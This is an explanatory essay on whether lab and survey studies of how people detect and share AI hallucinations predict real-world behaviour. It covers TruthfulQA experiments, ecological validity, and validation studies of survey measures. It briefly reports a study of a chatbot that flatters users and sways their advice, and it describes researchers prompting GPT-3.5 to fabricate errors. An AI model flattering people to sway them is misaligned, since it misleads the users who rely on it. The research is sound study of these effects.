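# Do lab studies of how people detect and spread AI errors predict what people do in real life?

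## What lab studies of AI errors measure, and what it would mean for them to predict behaviour

Chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from a very large body of writing, answer questions fluently but sometimes wrongly. An AI error, which most researchers call a hallucination, is a plausible statement by an AI system that is false or that its sources do not support. The harm an error does depends partly on whether the person who reads it notices it, checks it, acts on it or sends it to someone else.

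Much of the evidence on how people detect and spread AI errors comes from surveys and online experiments. Researchers show paid participants a set of AI answers, some true and some false, and ask how accurate each one seems. This rating, usually from 1 to 5, is called perceived accuracy. Some researchers also measure engagement, meaning whether participants like, dislike or share an answer. In a survey, sharing means only sharing intention, because participants say whether they would share an answer but don't actually share it. Discernment is the difference between how participants respond to true answers and how they respond to false ones.

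Lab studies of AI errors are quick to run, and the researcher knows exactly which answers are wrong, which is rarely clear from logs of ordinary chatbot use. Researchers disagree about how well the ratings and clicks collected in these studies match what people do outside them.

### One experiment in detail

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, measured perceived accuracy and engagement together. In January 2024 they recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 419 after removing incomplete and suspect submissions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a public set of 817 questions that test whether language models repeat common human misconceptions. The researchers left out politics, religion, superstition and trivia, and kept everyday topics such as health, law and money.

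OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (September 2023 version) wrote three short answers to each of 54 questions, one true, one with a minor error and one with a major error. The researchers got the true answer by simply asking the question, then checked it against other sources. To get the errors, they told the model it was playing a game that it would win by proving it could make things up. They asked it to change small details or add an exciting twist for a minor error, and to add substantial and noticeable fabrications while still trying to sound believable for a major one. When the question was about Napoleon's height, the true answer gave 5 feet 6.5 inches, the one with a minor error 5 feet 4, and the one with a major error 7 feet 2.

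Each participant saw 18 questions, each with one answer. Six answers were true, six had minor errors and six had major errors, and they appeared in random order. About half the participants also saw a warning beside every answer, modelled on ChatGPT's own, that read "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Participants could like, dislike or share each answer, or skip the buttons, before rating its accuracy. The researchers chose that order because earlier work on misinformation had found that asking people about accuracy can change what they then share.

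| | True answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean perceived accuracy (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.21 | 2.43 |
| Judged correctly | 72% | 29% | 53% |
| Rated "unsure" | 19% | 24% | 22% |
| Liked | 71% | 52% | 34% |
| Disliked | 10% | 28% | 48% |
| Shared | 15% | 12% | 11% |

Nahar and colleagues counted an error as detected if the participant chose either of the two "inaccurate" points on the five-point scale, so someone clicking at random would detect 40% of errors. Participants detected less than 40% of the minor errors. They marked about a quarter of these "unsure" and rated nearly half as somewhat or completely accurate. This looks more like a lean towards belief than an inability to tell the answers apart, since the average ratings fall in the right order by a wide margin.

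Sharing falls in roughly the right order too, but barely moves. The researchers expressed this with partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size:

partial eta squared = variation due to the factor ÷ (variation due to the factor + leftover error variation)

For veracity, meaning whether an answer was true, slightly wrong or badly wrong, the value was .59 for perceived accuracy, .46 for dislikes, .44 for likes and .02 for shares. Veracity therefore explained much of the variance in ratings and almost none in sharing. The .59 somewhat overstates the effect on individual ratings, because the analysis used each person's average over six answers, and averaging removes noise that a single rating would contain. The .02 may understate the effect on sharing a little, because shares were so rare. Participants shared 15% of the true answers, or fewer than one of the six on average, so the rate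 for errors could not fall much lower. Even so, badly wrong answers were shared about three quarters as often as true ones.

The warning also changed some measures but not others. It lowered the perceived accuracy of minor errors from 3.29 to 3.13 and of major errors from 2.56 to 2.30, but did not change that of true answers. Detection of major errors rose from 48% to 57%, and participants who saw the warning disliked more of the errors. Liking and sharing did not change significantly, and both groups shared 13% of answers. The warning would therefore appear effective in a study that collected only ratings but ineffective in one that collected only shares, even though both measures here came from the same people in the same quarter of an hour.

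Even within the survey, accuracy ratings were only weakly related to sharing. The perceived accuracy of major errors correlated at .71 with liking them but at only .28 with sharing them (a correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation). For true answers, the correlation between perceived accuracy and sharing was .08, too small to distinguish from zero. It would therefore be surprising if the ratings strongly predicted sharing outside the survey. Nahar and colleagues point to earlier findings that people share things for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

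Pressing the study's buttons was also quite different from posting to a few hundred acquaintances on a social network. The like and dislike buttons copied ChatGPT's, which send feedback privately to the company to help improve the model. The share button was based on ShareGPT, a site for passing on a conversation through a link. Participants spent about 13 minutes on the 18 answers. The researchers suspected that people on social media would do worse, because many do not read stories to the end or lack the time to check them.

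### Newer models and other tasks

A model from 2023 is old in this field. Nahar and colleagues expected that newer models would not write much more convincing falsehoods, based on an earlier comparison of small and large versions of GPT-2, but their own follow-up gives some reason to doubt this. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people each rated nine answers from GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1. Participants who saw only the question and answer rated true answers 3.98 on average, almost the same as in the earlier experiment. They rated answers with minor errors 3.66 and those with major errors 3.01, compared with 3.29 and 2.56 among participants in the earlier experiment who saw no warning. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the sample also changed, but it suggests that detection rates measured with GPT-3.5 are more likely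 to overstate than understate how well people detect newer models' errors.

The follow-up, which had no like or share buttons, mainly tested web search. One group saw three Google results beside each answer, and another had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot. Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of answers with minor errors to about 3.4 and those with major errors to about 2.6. Running their own search also raised participants' ratings of true answers to 4.16. About nine in ten of the search results contained a correct answer. Because participants had no choice about searching, the experiment measured the effect of searching, not how often people choose to search.

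The group's most recent experiment used answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in October 2025. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to rate true answers, errors of a single grade and, in most conditions, refusals to answer. True answers scored about 3.9 for accuracy and errors about 3.1. Participants also rated how satisfied they were with each answer, which is more like pressing a like button than rating accuracy. Errors satisfied people less than true answers did but far more than refusals, which scored between 1.2 and 1.9 out of 5, so people evidently value getting an answer even when they partly distrust it.

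In three experiments with models from 2023 to 2025, people on average rated true answers above false ones, but they still rated many false answers near or above the middle of the scale. However, all three experiments used the same kind of question, the same recruitment website, and errors that a model wrote on request. The results differ a good deal when those conditions change.

*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used errors that a model had made, without being prompted to, while describing photographs. Twenty-seven volunteers looked at a photograph for six seconds, read one sentence about it and judged whether the two matched, while caps recorded their brain activity. They were right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't necessarily mean that natural errors are easier to catch, because these participants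 had just seen the evidence, whereas someone reading about Napoleon's height must rely on memory. There is no single rate at which people detect AI errors, and the figures of 29%, 53% and 84% each describe a different combination of material and task.

Topic and feedback also affect how people rate AI answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without labels giving the chatbot's confidence or its sources. The labels shifted first impressions slightly, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Participants were skeptical of medical answers whatever the label. A rating given before someone learns the truth therefore doesn't measure their opinion afterwards, and users outside the lab may learn the truth late or never.

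The measured effect of warnings also depends on which outcome a study uses. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), participants answered questions using AI output that contained no, few or many errors. When the output had many errors, they got 56% of answers right without a warning, 69% with a standard warning and 81% with a warning tailored to the output. The warnings had a large effect on what people did, though only in a quiz. The result in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is closer to the one for sharing. In that study, 2,610 people discussed a real dilemma from their own lives with a chatbot that flattered them. Labels that disclosed the flattery made people think the chatbot was less objective, but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them.

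Reliance means letting an AI answer affect what one decides or does. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes it from skepticism, which is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking, and from verification, which is checking the answer against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Over-reliance is following an AI answer when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants who received no feedback did this 48% of the time with an assistant that was always wrong.

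### Ecological validity

Nahar and colleagues let participants press the buttons freely, or not at all, "to achieve higher ecological validity". Researchers now use "ecological validity" to mean how closely a study's materials, task and setting resemble those its conclusions are about, and so whether its results should hold there. The term originally had a narrower meaning, which is useful for studying AI errors.

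The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" for a property of cues. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* explains his idea through the task of judging a stranger's age, which the observer has to infer from cues such as grey hair. The ecological validity of grey hair is its correlation with people's actual age. Cue utilisation is the correlation between grey hair and the observer's guesses, and achievement is how well those guesses match the true ages. The observer does well by relying on each cue in proportion to its validity, and can go wrong by ignoring a good cue or trusting a useless one.

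Judging whether an AI answer is true is like guessing a stranger's age. The reader cannot see the truth directly, so they go by tone, detail, citations and fit with what they already know. When researchers ask a model to write errors, they also determine, perhaps without meaning to, how well those cues separate true answers from false ones. One major error in the 2024 experiment included the phrase "closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide". A participant who marks down anything that sounds like a tabloid will catch that error and several others like it. That habit would not catch the errors a chatbot makes unprompted if they are written in the same sober prose as its true answers, as they may be.

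This would make lab participants look better than ordinary users, but there is also a bias in the other direction. People often ask a chatbot about their own work, town or illness, which they know more about than a stranger rating general questions would. The lab results alone can't show which bias is larger. In their 2026 experiment, Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that errors created for a study may differ from those that arise in use.

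Brunswik's remedy was representative design, which means sampling situations as carefully as people. *Keep it real* recounts his complaint that psychologists apply a double standard, because they sample people with care so that they can generalise to a population, but pick their stimuli and tasks by hand. The TruthfulQA experiments show the same imbalance. The researchers calculated beforehand how many people they needed, but their questions were the first to pass a set of filters, from a list designed to catch language models out, not to reflect what people ask them. Two thirds of the answers in the 2024 experiment were also wrong. That base rate of errors (the share of the answers a person meets that are wrong) is high for any product people would keep using.

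Later psychologists used "ecological validity" more loosely, to mean resemblance to life in general. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings* quotes a textbook definition that requires conditions "similar to the natural setting where the results will be applied". The paper divides this requirement into three parts: representative participants, representative conditions, and a task that uses the same mental processes as the everyday one. Accuracy ratings seem weakest on the third part, because rating an answer means asking oneself whether it is true, and a person who wants a recipe or a paragraph for a report may never ask that.

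In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) think the term "ecological validity", as now loosely used, does more harm than good. They say researchers use it to praise or dismiss experiments without stating which definition they mean or how they applied it. They trace the habit to a dispute at the end of the nineteenth century over Edward Thorndike's studies of learning, in which he timed how long cats took to escape from boxes. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills called the boxes unnatural without saying what was unfit about them. Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike on this point. They argue that nobody can tell whether an experiment is "artificial" or "simple" just by inspecting it, and that "real world" has no definition. They advise naming the particular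 context one cares about, then asking which of its features the experiment contains.

The advice suits AI errors because "real life" covers very different situations. A nurse reads a chatbot's summary of a drug's side effects, a student pastes a paragraph into an essay, someone sends a screenshot to a family group chat, and someone else presses thumbs-up because the answer came quickly. These people differ in what they have at stake and how they can check the answer, and only some of them are sharing anything. The button in the 2024 experiment may be a fair model of pressing thumbs-up but a poor model of sending a screenshot to the group chat.

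Holleman and colleagues' critique does not justify every experiment, and Mills might have been right about the cats. Researchers can find out by comparing an experiment's predictions with what happens in the named context. Clinicians who test patients with brain injuries already use "ecological validity" in roughly this sense. Holleman and colleagues note that for these clinicians it means how well a test predicts a patient's difficulties in daily life. A paper test might predict those difficulties better than a mock supermarket does, even though it looks nothing like a real one. Resemblance to real life gives some reason to hope that a test will predict behaviour there, but researchers still need to check whether it does.

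### Four kinds of prediction

A survey can predict at least four different things, so "Does the survey predict behaviour?" is too vague to answer even when the context is fixed.

A lab study might predict which items spread most. In the 2024 experiment, true answers got more shares than errors, and researchers could check whether the same holds when people pass on chatbot answers in real life. That check would cover only how the items rank, not the total number of shares.

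A lab study might predict which people AI errors are most likely to mislead. Nahar and colleagues measured need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. People low on this trait rated true answers 0.93 points higher for accuracy than errors, while people high on it rated them 0.72 points higher. If this difference carries over to daily use, people who strongly dislike ambiguity should be misled by AI errors more often.

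A lab study might predict how often people do something. Taken literally, a share rate of 11% for major errors means that users pass on about one in nine of the major errors they see. People's statements about what they will do are also predictions of this kind. A seventeen-year-old whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said that if a chatbot were highly confident and wrong, "I would probably not use AI again", but an interview can't establish whether he would stop.

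Lastly, a lab study might predict the effect of a change, such as adding a warning, a confidence label or a row of search results. The difference the change makes to an outcome is called its treatment effect. If the 2024 experiment predicts treatment effects in real life, a warning on a live chatbot will make people trust errors a little less but won't change how often they share them.

An invented example shows how easily these can differ. Suppose a chatbot gives three wrong answers, A, B and C, each to the same number of users, half of them daily users and half occasional ones. In a survey, a similar mix of people see the three answers and say whether they would forward each one. The company then counts in its behavioural records, the logs of what users did, how many users forwarded each answer.

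| What one wants to know | Survey | Logs | Is the survey right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answers spread most | A 40%, B 20%, C 12% | A 2%, B 1%, C 0.6% | Yes |
| Which users forward errors more | Occasional 30%, daily 18% | Occasional 0.8%, daily 1.6% | No, the order is reversed |
| How often users forward an error | 24% | 1.2% | No, it is 20 times too high |
| What a warning does | Falls from 24% to 18% | Stays at 1.2% | No |

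Everything in the example is plausible. The survey ranks the answers correctly because people find A more interesting than C both in the survey and in real life. It overstates forwarding because saying yes has no consequences. Daily users may be more cautious in what they say and still forward more because forwarding is part of their job. The warning works on survey participants because they read it, but not on users who stopped noticing it after the first week.

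The correlation between survey and logs across the three answers is exactly 1. Correlation ignores scale, so it is 1 whenever every real rate equals the survey rate multiplied by the same positive number, whether that number is one half or one twentieth. A high correlation across items, reported alone, is therefore good evidence that the survey ranks the items correctly, but no evidence of how often the behaviour happens in real life. It also doesn't show that the survey ranks people correctly, since a survey can get the order of the answers right and still rank the users in reverse.

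A survey can also be right about the relative effect of a treatment and wrong about the absolute effect. Suppose the warning had worked on real users after all and cut forwarding from 1.2% to 0.9%. The survey would have been right that a warning removes a quarter of the forwarding, but its drop of 6 percentage points would have been far larger than the 0.3 points in the logs. It could still help a company choose between two warnings, but it would mislead someone estimating how many false medical answers a warning would stop people from forwarding.

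Each kind of prediction needs different evidence. To test a ranking of items, a researcher needs counts of what happened to the same items, or very similar ones, outside the survey. To test a ranking of people, the researcher has to link each person's survey answers to that person's own records, which requires consent and usually a company's cooperation. To test a predicted frequency, the researcher needs to know how many people saw the error as well as how many passed it on, and public posts show only the second number. To test the effect of a treatment such as a warning, the researcher could compare logs from before and after it was introduced, but this is weak evidence because the chatbot, its users and the news may also have changed. The strongest test is to show the warning to a randomly chosen group of a working product's users and compare their behaviour with that of users who don't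 see it.

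## The case that survey answers track real sharing

Psychologists studying why people share false headlines, and what might stop them, ran into this problem before chatbots were widely used. Social network logs record what people shared but rarely why. Experiments on a live network are hard to run and can raise ethical problems, and privacy rules often keep researchers from linking someone's posts to their survey answers. Many psychologists therefore show headlines to paid participants and ask which ones they would share.

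Researchers who defend using surveys to study sharing accept that people may misjudge how much they share. But they expect headlines that more people say they would share in a survey to also be shared by more people on their phones, and for much the same reasons. If so, a survey can show what kind of content spreads even if all its percentages are wrong.

Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, tested whether survey answers track real sharing. They gave three reasons to doubt it. People may have little insight into their own sharing. The people who take surveys on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, may differ from the people who use social media. And a survey doesn't show which friends have already liked or shared an item. If any of these problems were severe, the headlines that participants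 were more willing to share would be shared no more often on Twitter than the rest.

### Headlines on Twitter

The survey data came from two of the team's earlier experiments, with 505 and 488 American participants. Participants saw real headlines about American politics, laid out like Facebook posts. About half were true, and both the true and false ones included headlines that favoured each party. One false headline was about Hillary Clinton filing for divorce. In the first experiment, participants answered yes or no to whether they would consider sharing each headline. In the second, they could also answer "maybe", which the researchers counted as yes. About 250 people judged each headline. Mosleh and colleagues left out their other experiments because participants had rated each headline's accuracy just before the sharing question, a problem Nahar and colleagues avoided by putting the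 share button first.

To measure real sharing, the researchers searched Twitter for every tweet from January 2016 to early March 2019 that contained all the words of a headline, then counted those tweets and their retweets. They found at least one tweet for 68 of the 75 headlines. A few headlines get most of the shares, so the researchers used the logarithm of each count. On a log scale, the step from 10 shares to 100 is as large as the step from 1,000 to 10,000, which keeps one viral story from dominating the result.

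Headlines that more participants said they would share also got more shares on Twitter. Mosleh and colleagues report a correlation of .44 across 67 headlines in the abstract of the final published version, but .47 across 68 in the body. There seems to be no published correction explaining the difference, which is too small to matter much, and .44 is the more cautious figure. According to the abstract, when the proportion of participants willing to share a headline was 20 percentage points higher, the headline had on average ten times as many shares.

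The correlation held in every check the researchers tried. It was .43 for original tweets alone, .46 for retweets alone, and .43 when they divided each count by the headline's age, since older headlines had had more time to be shared. It fell to .36 when they excluded headlines with ten shares or fewer. The most important check was controlling for whether the headlines were true. People shared true headlines more than false ones both in the survey and on Twitter, so truth alone might have produced the whole correlation. With this control, the relationship weakened only slightly. It also held when the researchers controlled for how familiar the headlines were.

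A correlation of .44 is respectable by the standards of psychology. Its square, about 19%, is the share of variance that the two measures have in common. The other 81% of the variation in logged shares goes with something else, such as who posted the headline first or what was in the news that week. A guessing game makes the number more concrete. Someone has to say which of two headlines got more shares, and always picks the one that more survey participants were willing to share. If both measures are roughly normal (bell-shaped), the chance of being right is

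½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. For r = .44 that is about 64%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Since 67 headlines is a small sample, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about .22 to .62, which in the guessing game means anything from 57% to 71%.

Mosleh and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound. Twitter counts also depend on bots, the standing of whoever posted a headline and the events of the day, none of which the survey includes, and these would make any true relationship look weaker. This reasoning holds if those influences are unrelated to what participants like, but not if something inflated both measures, for instance if participants favoured headlines because they had already seen them everywhere. The researchers think that is unlikely, because they found in an earlier experiment that familiarity makes people less willing to share a story.

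The tenfold difference doesn't directly measure how much more willing each person was to share, because a retweet puts a headline in front of new people, some of whom retweet it too. Suppose each share reaches 100 people. If 0.5% of them pass the headline on, each share leads to another half a share on average, and the chain ends after about two shares in total. If 0.9% pass it on, the total is about ten, so less than doubling people's willingness to share produces five times as many shares.

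In the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the share rate was 4 points higher for true answers than for badly wrong ones. If the Twitter slope applied, the true answers would get about 1.6 times as many real shares. But a chatbot usually gives its answer to one person, so without a chain of retweets to multiply it, the real gap could well be smaller.

Most experimenters care more about what drives sharing than about the total number of shares. Mosleh and colleagues therefore correlated eight features of the headlines with sharing in the survey and on Twitter. False headlines and headlines with moral words were shared significantly less in both places. The other six features, including emotional language, religious language and complexity, had no significant relationship with sharing in either.

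The sizes were less alike: falsehood correlated with sharing at −.54 in the survey and −.34 on Twitter, so participants may have looked more discerning than Twitter users were. With so few headlines, the gap could be chance, but the first experiment's instructions also included a paragraph about the fact-checking site Snopes, which could have made participants think about accuracy. A survey measuring how much less people share AI errors than true answers would probably overestimate the difference too, particularly if it is openly about errors.

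Other researchers now cite the Twitter result to justify the method. In *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing*, participants said whether they would share political news that did or did not suit their views. The paper defends this measure by citing Mosleh and colleagues, along with evidence that stories people find interesting in online experiments do well on social media. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* also cites a field experiment on Twitter in its defence, one of several platform trials of prompts that remind people about accuracy.

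Mosleh and colleagues were more careful about what they had shown than some who later cited their work. They studied only American political headlines and said that other kinds of content might behave differently. That caution applies to chatbot answers about tax or a rash. They compared headlines rather than people, so they could not tell whether the participants who said they would share a headline were the ones who would. They also did not test whether something that changes sharing intentions would change sharing on Twitter. Of the four kinds of prediction, they had good evidence for the first, which items spread most, and none for the other three.

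### From items to people

Evidence about people is harder to get. Guess, Munger and colleagues (2018), in *How Accurate Are Survey Responses on Social Media and Politics?*, asked people during the 2016 American election campaign how often they posted. They then compared the answers with respondents' Twitter and Facebook accounts, using a machine-learning classifier to identify the posts about politics.

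Mosleh and colleagues report that how often people said they tweeted correlated at .47 with how often they did, and at .45 for political tweets. Those who said they tweeted once a day averaged 1.23 tweets a day, which is close. On Facebook, the corresponding correlations were .38 and .32, and people greatly overestimated how much they shared.

Survey answers about Twitter were accurate on average but contained a lot of error about individuals. Guess and colleagues call the discrepancies between what particular people said and did "worrying", and they also found extreme outliers. In a hypothetical group of ten people who all say they tweet once a day, nine might tweet 0.3 times a day and the tenth 9.6 times. The group's average would be 1.23, close to what they reported, even though nobody answered accurately. Guess and colleagues recommend offering answers that cover a wider range of activity,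 so that very heavy users have an option that fits, and defining what counts as a post about politics.

People in that study were also describing an existing habit, such as tweeting every day, which they could recall. A participant who says "I would share this chatbot answer" is guessing about a single choice, perhaps of a kind they have never made. The finding therefore supports surveys that ask how often people forward chatbot answers more than it supports experiments on AI errors that ask whether participants would share one.

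A second kind of person-level evidence comes from testing whether a trait measured in a survey correlates with behaviour outside it. For *Cognitive reflection correlates with behavior on Twitter*, Mosleh, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) gave 1,901 Twitter users the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. For example, many people think a runner who passes the person in second place is now first, but the runner is second. Earlier surveys had found that people who do well on the test are better at telling true headlines from false ones and say they would share fewer false ones. Critics had reason to doubt that this would hold in daily life, because the headlines in those surveys were few, hand-picked and often blatantly false.

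The participants gave their Twitter usernames, and the researchers collected their public tweets. Of these, 11,295 tweets from 728 users linked to one of 60 news sites that professional fact-checkers had rated for trustworthiness. People with higher scores on the test shared links from more trustworthy sites. They were more likely to retweet the BBC, for example, and less likely to retweet the Daily Mail. They also followed fewer accounts, but scores were not significantly related to how much people tweeted or how many tweets they marked as favourites.

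Scores on a few survey puzzles were thus related to what people posted on their own, but the effect was small. The coefficient for the trustworthiness of the shared sites was .078 for each standard deviation in test score, less than half the size of the coefficient for political conservatism in the same analysis (−.177). An effect this small can support a claim about groups but would be nearly useless for identifying which users will share bad sources. Nahar and colleagues found that people who dislike ambiguity are worse at telling true answers from errors. That finding may carry over to real life in the same weak way, though the puzzles and the closure scale measure different things.

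### Swiss citizenship votes

The best evidence that surveys can identify causes, and not only rankings, comes from offline behavior, in Swiss votes on citizenship. Until 2003, some Swiss towns held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, including sex, age, country of origin, education and command of German, and then voted in secret. Because researchers know exactly what information the voters were given, which is very unusual for a real choice, they can estimate how much each attribute changed the vote.

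In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) repeated the exercise as a survey. In 2014 they recruited 1,979 citizens from the same towns, showed them invented applicants with randomly chosen attributes, and asked them to accept or reject each one. Some participants read a vignette, a short description in prose, while others saw a conjoint design, which lists the same attributes in a table. Some judged one applicant at a time, others judged two together, and one group had to choose between the two. The researchers repeated this forced choice with students and staff of a Zurich university.

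In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. No other factor had nearly as large an effect. People might well hide such a preference from a researcher, so this is a hard test of whether survey answers match real votes.

| Survey design | Average gap from the real effects (percentage points) | Largest gap | Participants who accepted everyone |
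|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in prose | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in prose | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

The best design came within 2 points of the real effects on average, across 21 effects and after a gap of more than ten years. It almost exactly reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. Its predictions for the real applicants correlated at .44 with the actual share of votes against them. The correlation for the headlines was also .44, but here there is a ceiling to compare it with, since a model fitted to the real votes using the same attributes reached only .58.

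The prose description of one applicant looked most like the real leaflet, but responses to it did not show the origin penalty at all. This illustrates Holleman and colleagues' point about ecological validity, since the survey that most resembled the real decision was one of the worst at predicting it. Hainmueller and colleagues think the reason is effort. Participants who saw two applicants spent about 60% longer on the task, and fewer of them approved every applicant. If they are right, studies of AI errors that show one answer at a time might predict real behavior better if they showed two. But comparing answers also makes errors easier to notice, which could change what the study is measuring.

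Even the best design badly underestimated how often real applicants were rejected. It predicted 21%, and the true figure was 37%. None of the other designs that let participants accept everyone came closer.

The Swiss findings may not generalise far, because referendum voters read a description and decide yes or no, which is much like filling in a survey, whereas people who share things online are usually doing something else at the time. When Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, ran a similar test on employers, the survey failed to predict their real behaviour. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German firms offering apprenticeships and recorded the replies. Eight weeks later they asked the same firms to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it.

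The survey was unusually realistic. Employers saw a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate for each applicant, then made a yes-or-no decision about inviting them. The researchers varied the applicant's apparent ethnic origin, which is a sensitive matter, and whether the applicant had dropped out of higher education, which is much less so. The survey results did not correspond well with the real replies on either. The match was still poor after the researchers left out employers who gave socially desirable answers or made little effort, which counts against the idea that a survey only needs engaged respondents. Only 16% of the firms took part, but they closely resembled the full set in size and location.

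### The data-donation study

The hardest evidence for defenders of surveys to explain comes from a study that asked people about a clearly described act and later recorded whether the same people did it. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) used a 2022 survey of 1,000 people in Hungary about donating their social media data to science. Each participant read 12 descriptions of possible studies, which differed in payment, platforms and kinds of data, and rated their willingness to take part from 0 to 10. Nine months later the researchers invited them to a real study of this kind. Of the 769 who were still reachable and eligible, 62% consented and 21% donated their data.

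Willingness was only moderately related to donation (eta = .28), explaining about 8% of the variation in who donated. The donation rate was 7.7% among people who gave the lowest possible willingness score and 34.7% among those who gave the highest, so about two thirds of the most willing people did not donate.

The survey also failed on several points to identify what makes people donate. Education had no significant relationship with stated willingness, but the model's predicted chance of actually donating rose from under 10% for the least educated to over 30% for university graduates. The predicted share of people willing to donate rose from less than 20% among those low in openness to experience, a personality trait, to more than 65% among those high in it, yet openness had no detectable effect on donation. Someone who had only the survey would have concluded that personality matters and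 education doesn't. This contradicts the claim that survey answers are at least right about the reasons for people's behavior.

The best reply is that donating data took far more work than sharing a headline, which takes a tap or two. Participants had to request their files from Facebook and Google, download them, upload them to another site and fill in a questionnaire that took half an hour or more. Many who wanted to help may have been unable to, which would explain why education mattered for donating but not for wanting to donate. The theory of planned behaviour, a standard account in psychology of how intentions become actions, also predicts a weaker link between the two when people have little control over the outcome or see it as risky, and both conditions apply to donating private data.

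The delay between the survey and the donation request may also have weakened the link between answers and behavior. Kmetty and Stefkovics contrast their results with an earlier study by Keusch and colleagues, who asked for Facebook data at the end of the same survey. Stated willingness was again far too high, with about 80% willing and only about a third of the participants completing the donation, but much the same factors predicted both. The study with the shorter delay is the fairer comparison for survey questions about sharing, because participants could share a post within seconds of answering.

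The correlation of .28 is also low partly because donation was a yes-or-no outcome and only 21% of people donated. A bell-shaped willingness score can't have a correlation above about .71 with an outcome like that, however well it predicts, so .28 is less weak than it looks. It also describes individual people, whereas the .44 for headlines is based on each headline's average over about 250 participants, which removes most of the noise in individual answers.

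Finally, the study did not test treatment effects. Kmetty and Stefkovics note that experimental manipulations, such as offering more money, might still work in reality as they did in the survey. They have slight evidence for this: willingness scores from the descriptions with the highest payment, which was close to what the real study paid, were better predictors of who donated than scores averaged over all 12 descriptions. Randomly assigning different payments in the real study would have settled the question.

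The reply is convincing for quick, easy acts, such as liking an answer or forwarding a screenshot, and the evidence on headlines still holds. It is much less convincing for acts that take effort. Looking up a chatbot's claim in a second source is more like donating data than pressing a share button, so what people say about checking AI answers deserves more suspicion than what they say about sharing them.

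## The case that surveys leave out the setting in which people share

Some researchers doubt survey evidence even for an act as easy as sharing, because participants answer in a setting so unlike a social network. Crum, Spencer and colleagues (2024) make this complaint in *Misinformation research needs ecological validity*.

The critics first argue that surveys make people pay more attention to a false claim than they would on a phone. On a phone, the claim is one post among dozens, and people scroll past most of them. In a typical survey it appears alone on the screen, so nearly everyone reads it. The participant then has to answer a question about it, and so forms an opinion they might never have formed otherwise. On a real network, people also share in front of an audience. Friends may laugh, argue or think less of the person who posted, and some posts get likes while others get none,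 but nobody the participant knows sees a survey answer. The survey is also over in minutes, whereas people can see the same claim many times over several months in real life. Any of these differences could change what people believe or share, so the critics want researchers to add the missing features to their studies before drawing conclusions about real life.

Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *What do we study when we study misinformation?*, counted how often experiments leave these features out. They screened 8,469 papers published between January 2016 and July 2022 and found 555 papers, containing 759 studies, in which people were shown misinformation about the real world. About 95% of the studies used text, with or without a picture, and most of those texts were one or two sentences long. A third of the studies presented the claim without any context, such as the format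 of a news story or a Facebook post. Fewer than 7% left any delay before measuring the outcome, and only three studies reported a delay of more than a week. Half the studies sampled Americans, and about 40% used political claims. Fewer than half showed participants true items as well as false ones, so the rest could not measure discernment.

The studies also measured a narrow range of outcomes. Researchers measured belief in 78% of the studies and sharing intention in 18%, but recorded actual sharing in only five studies. Only one study measured offline behaviour, specifically how fast people tapped keys. Murphy and colleagues advise researchers who measured only beliefs, attitudes or sharing intentions not to draw conclusions about behaviour. That advice is stricter than necessary for predicting which headlines spread, because survey answers did track sharing on Twitter. Their count also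 covers only studies in which researchers showed people the misinformation, so it leaves out those that only analysed records of what people shared. Still, the experiments on AI errors by Nahar and colleagues closely fit this pattern of narrow outcomes.

### Adding the thought of sharing

Researchers who list the features that surveys leave out still have to test whether any of them matters, by adding a feature for some participants and seeing whether the results change.

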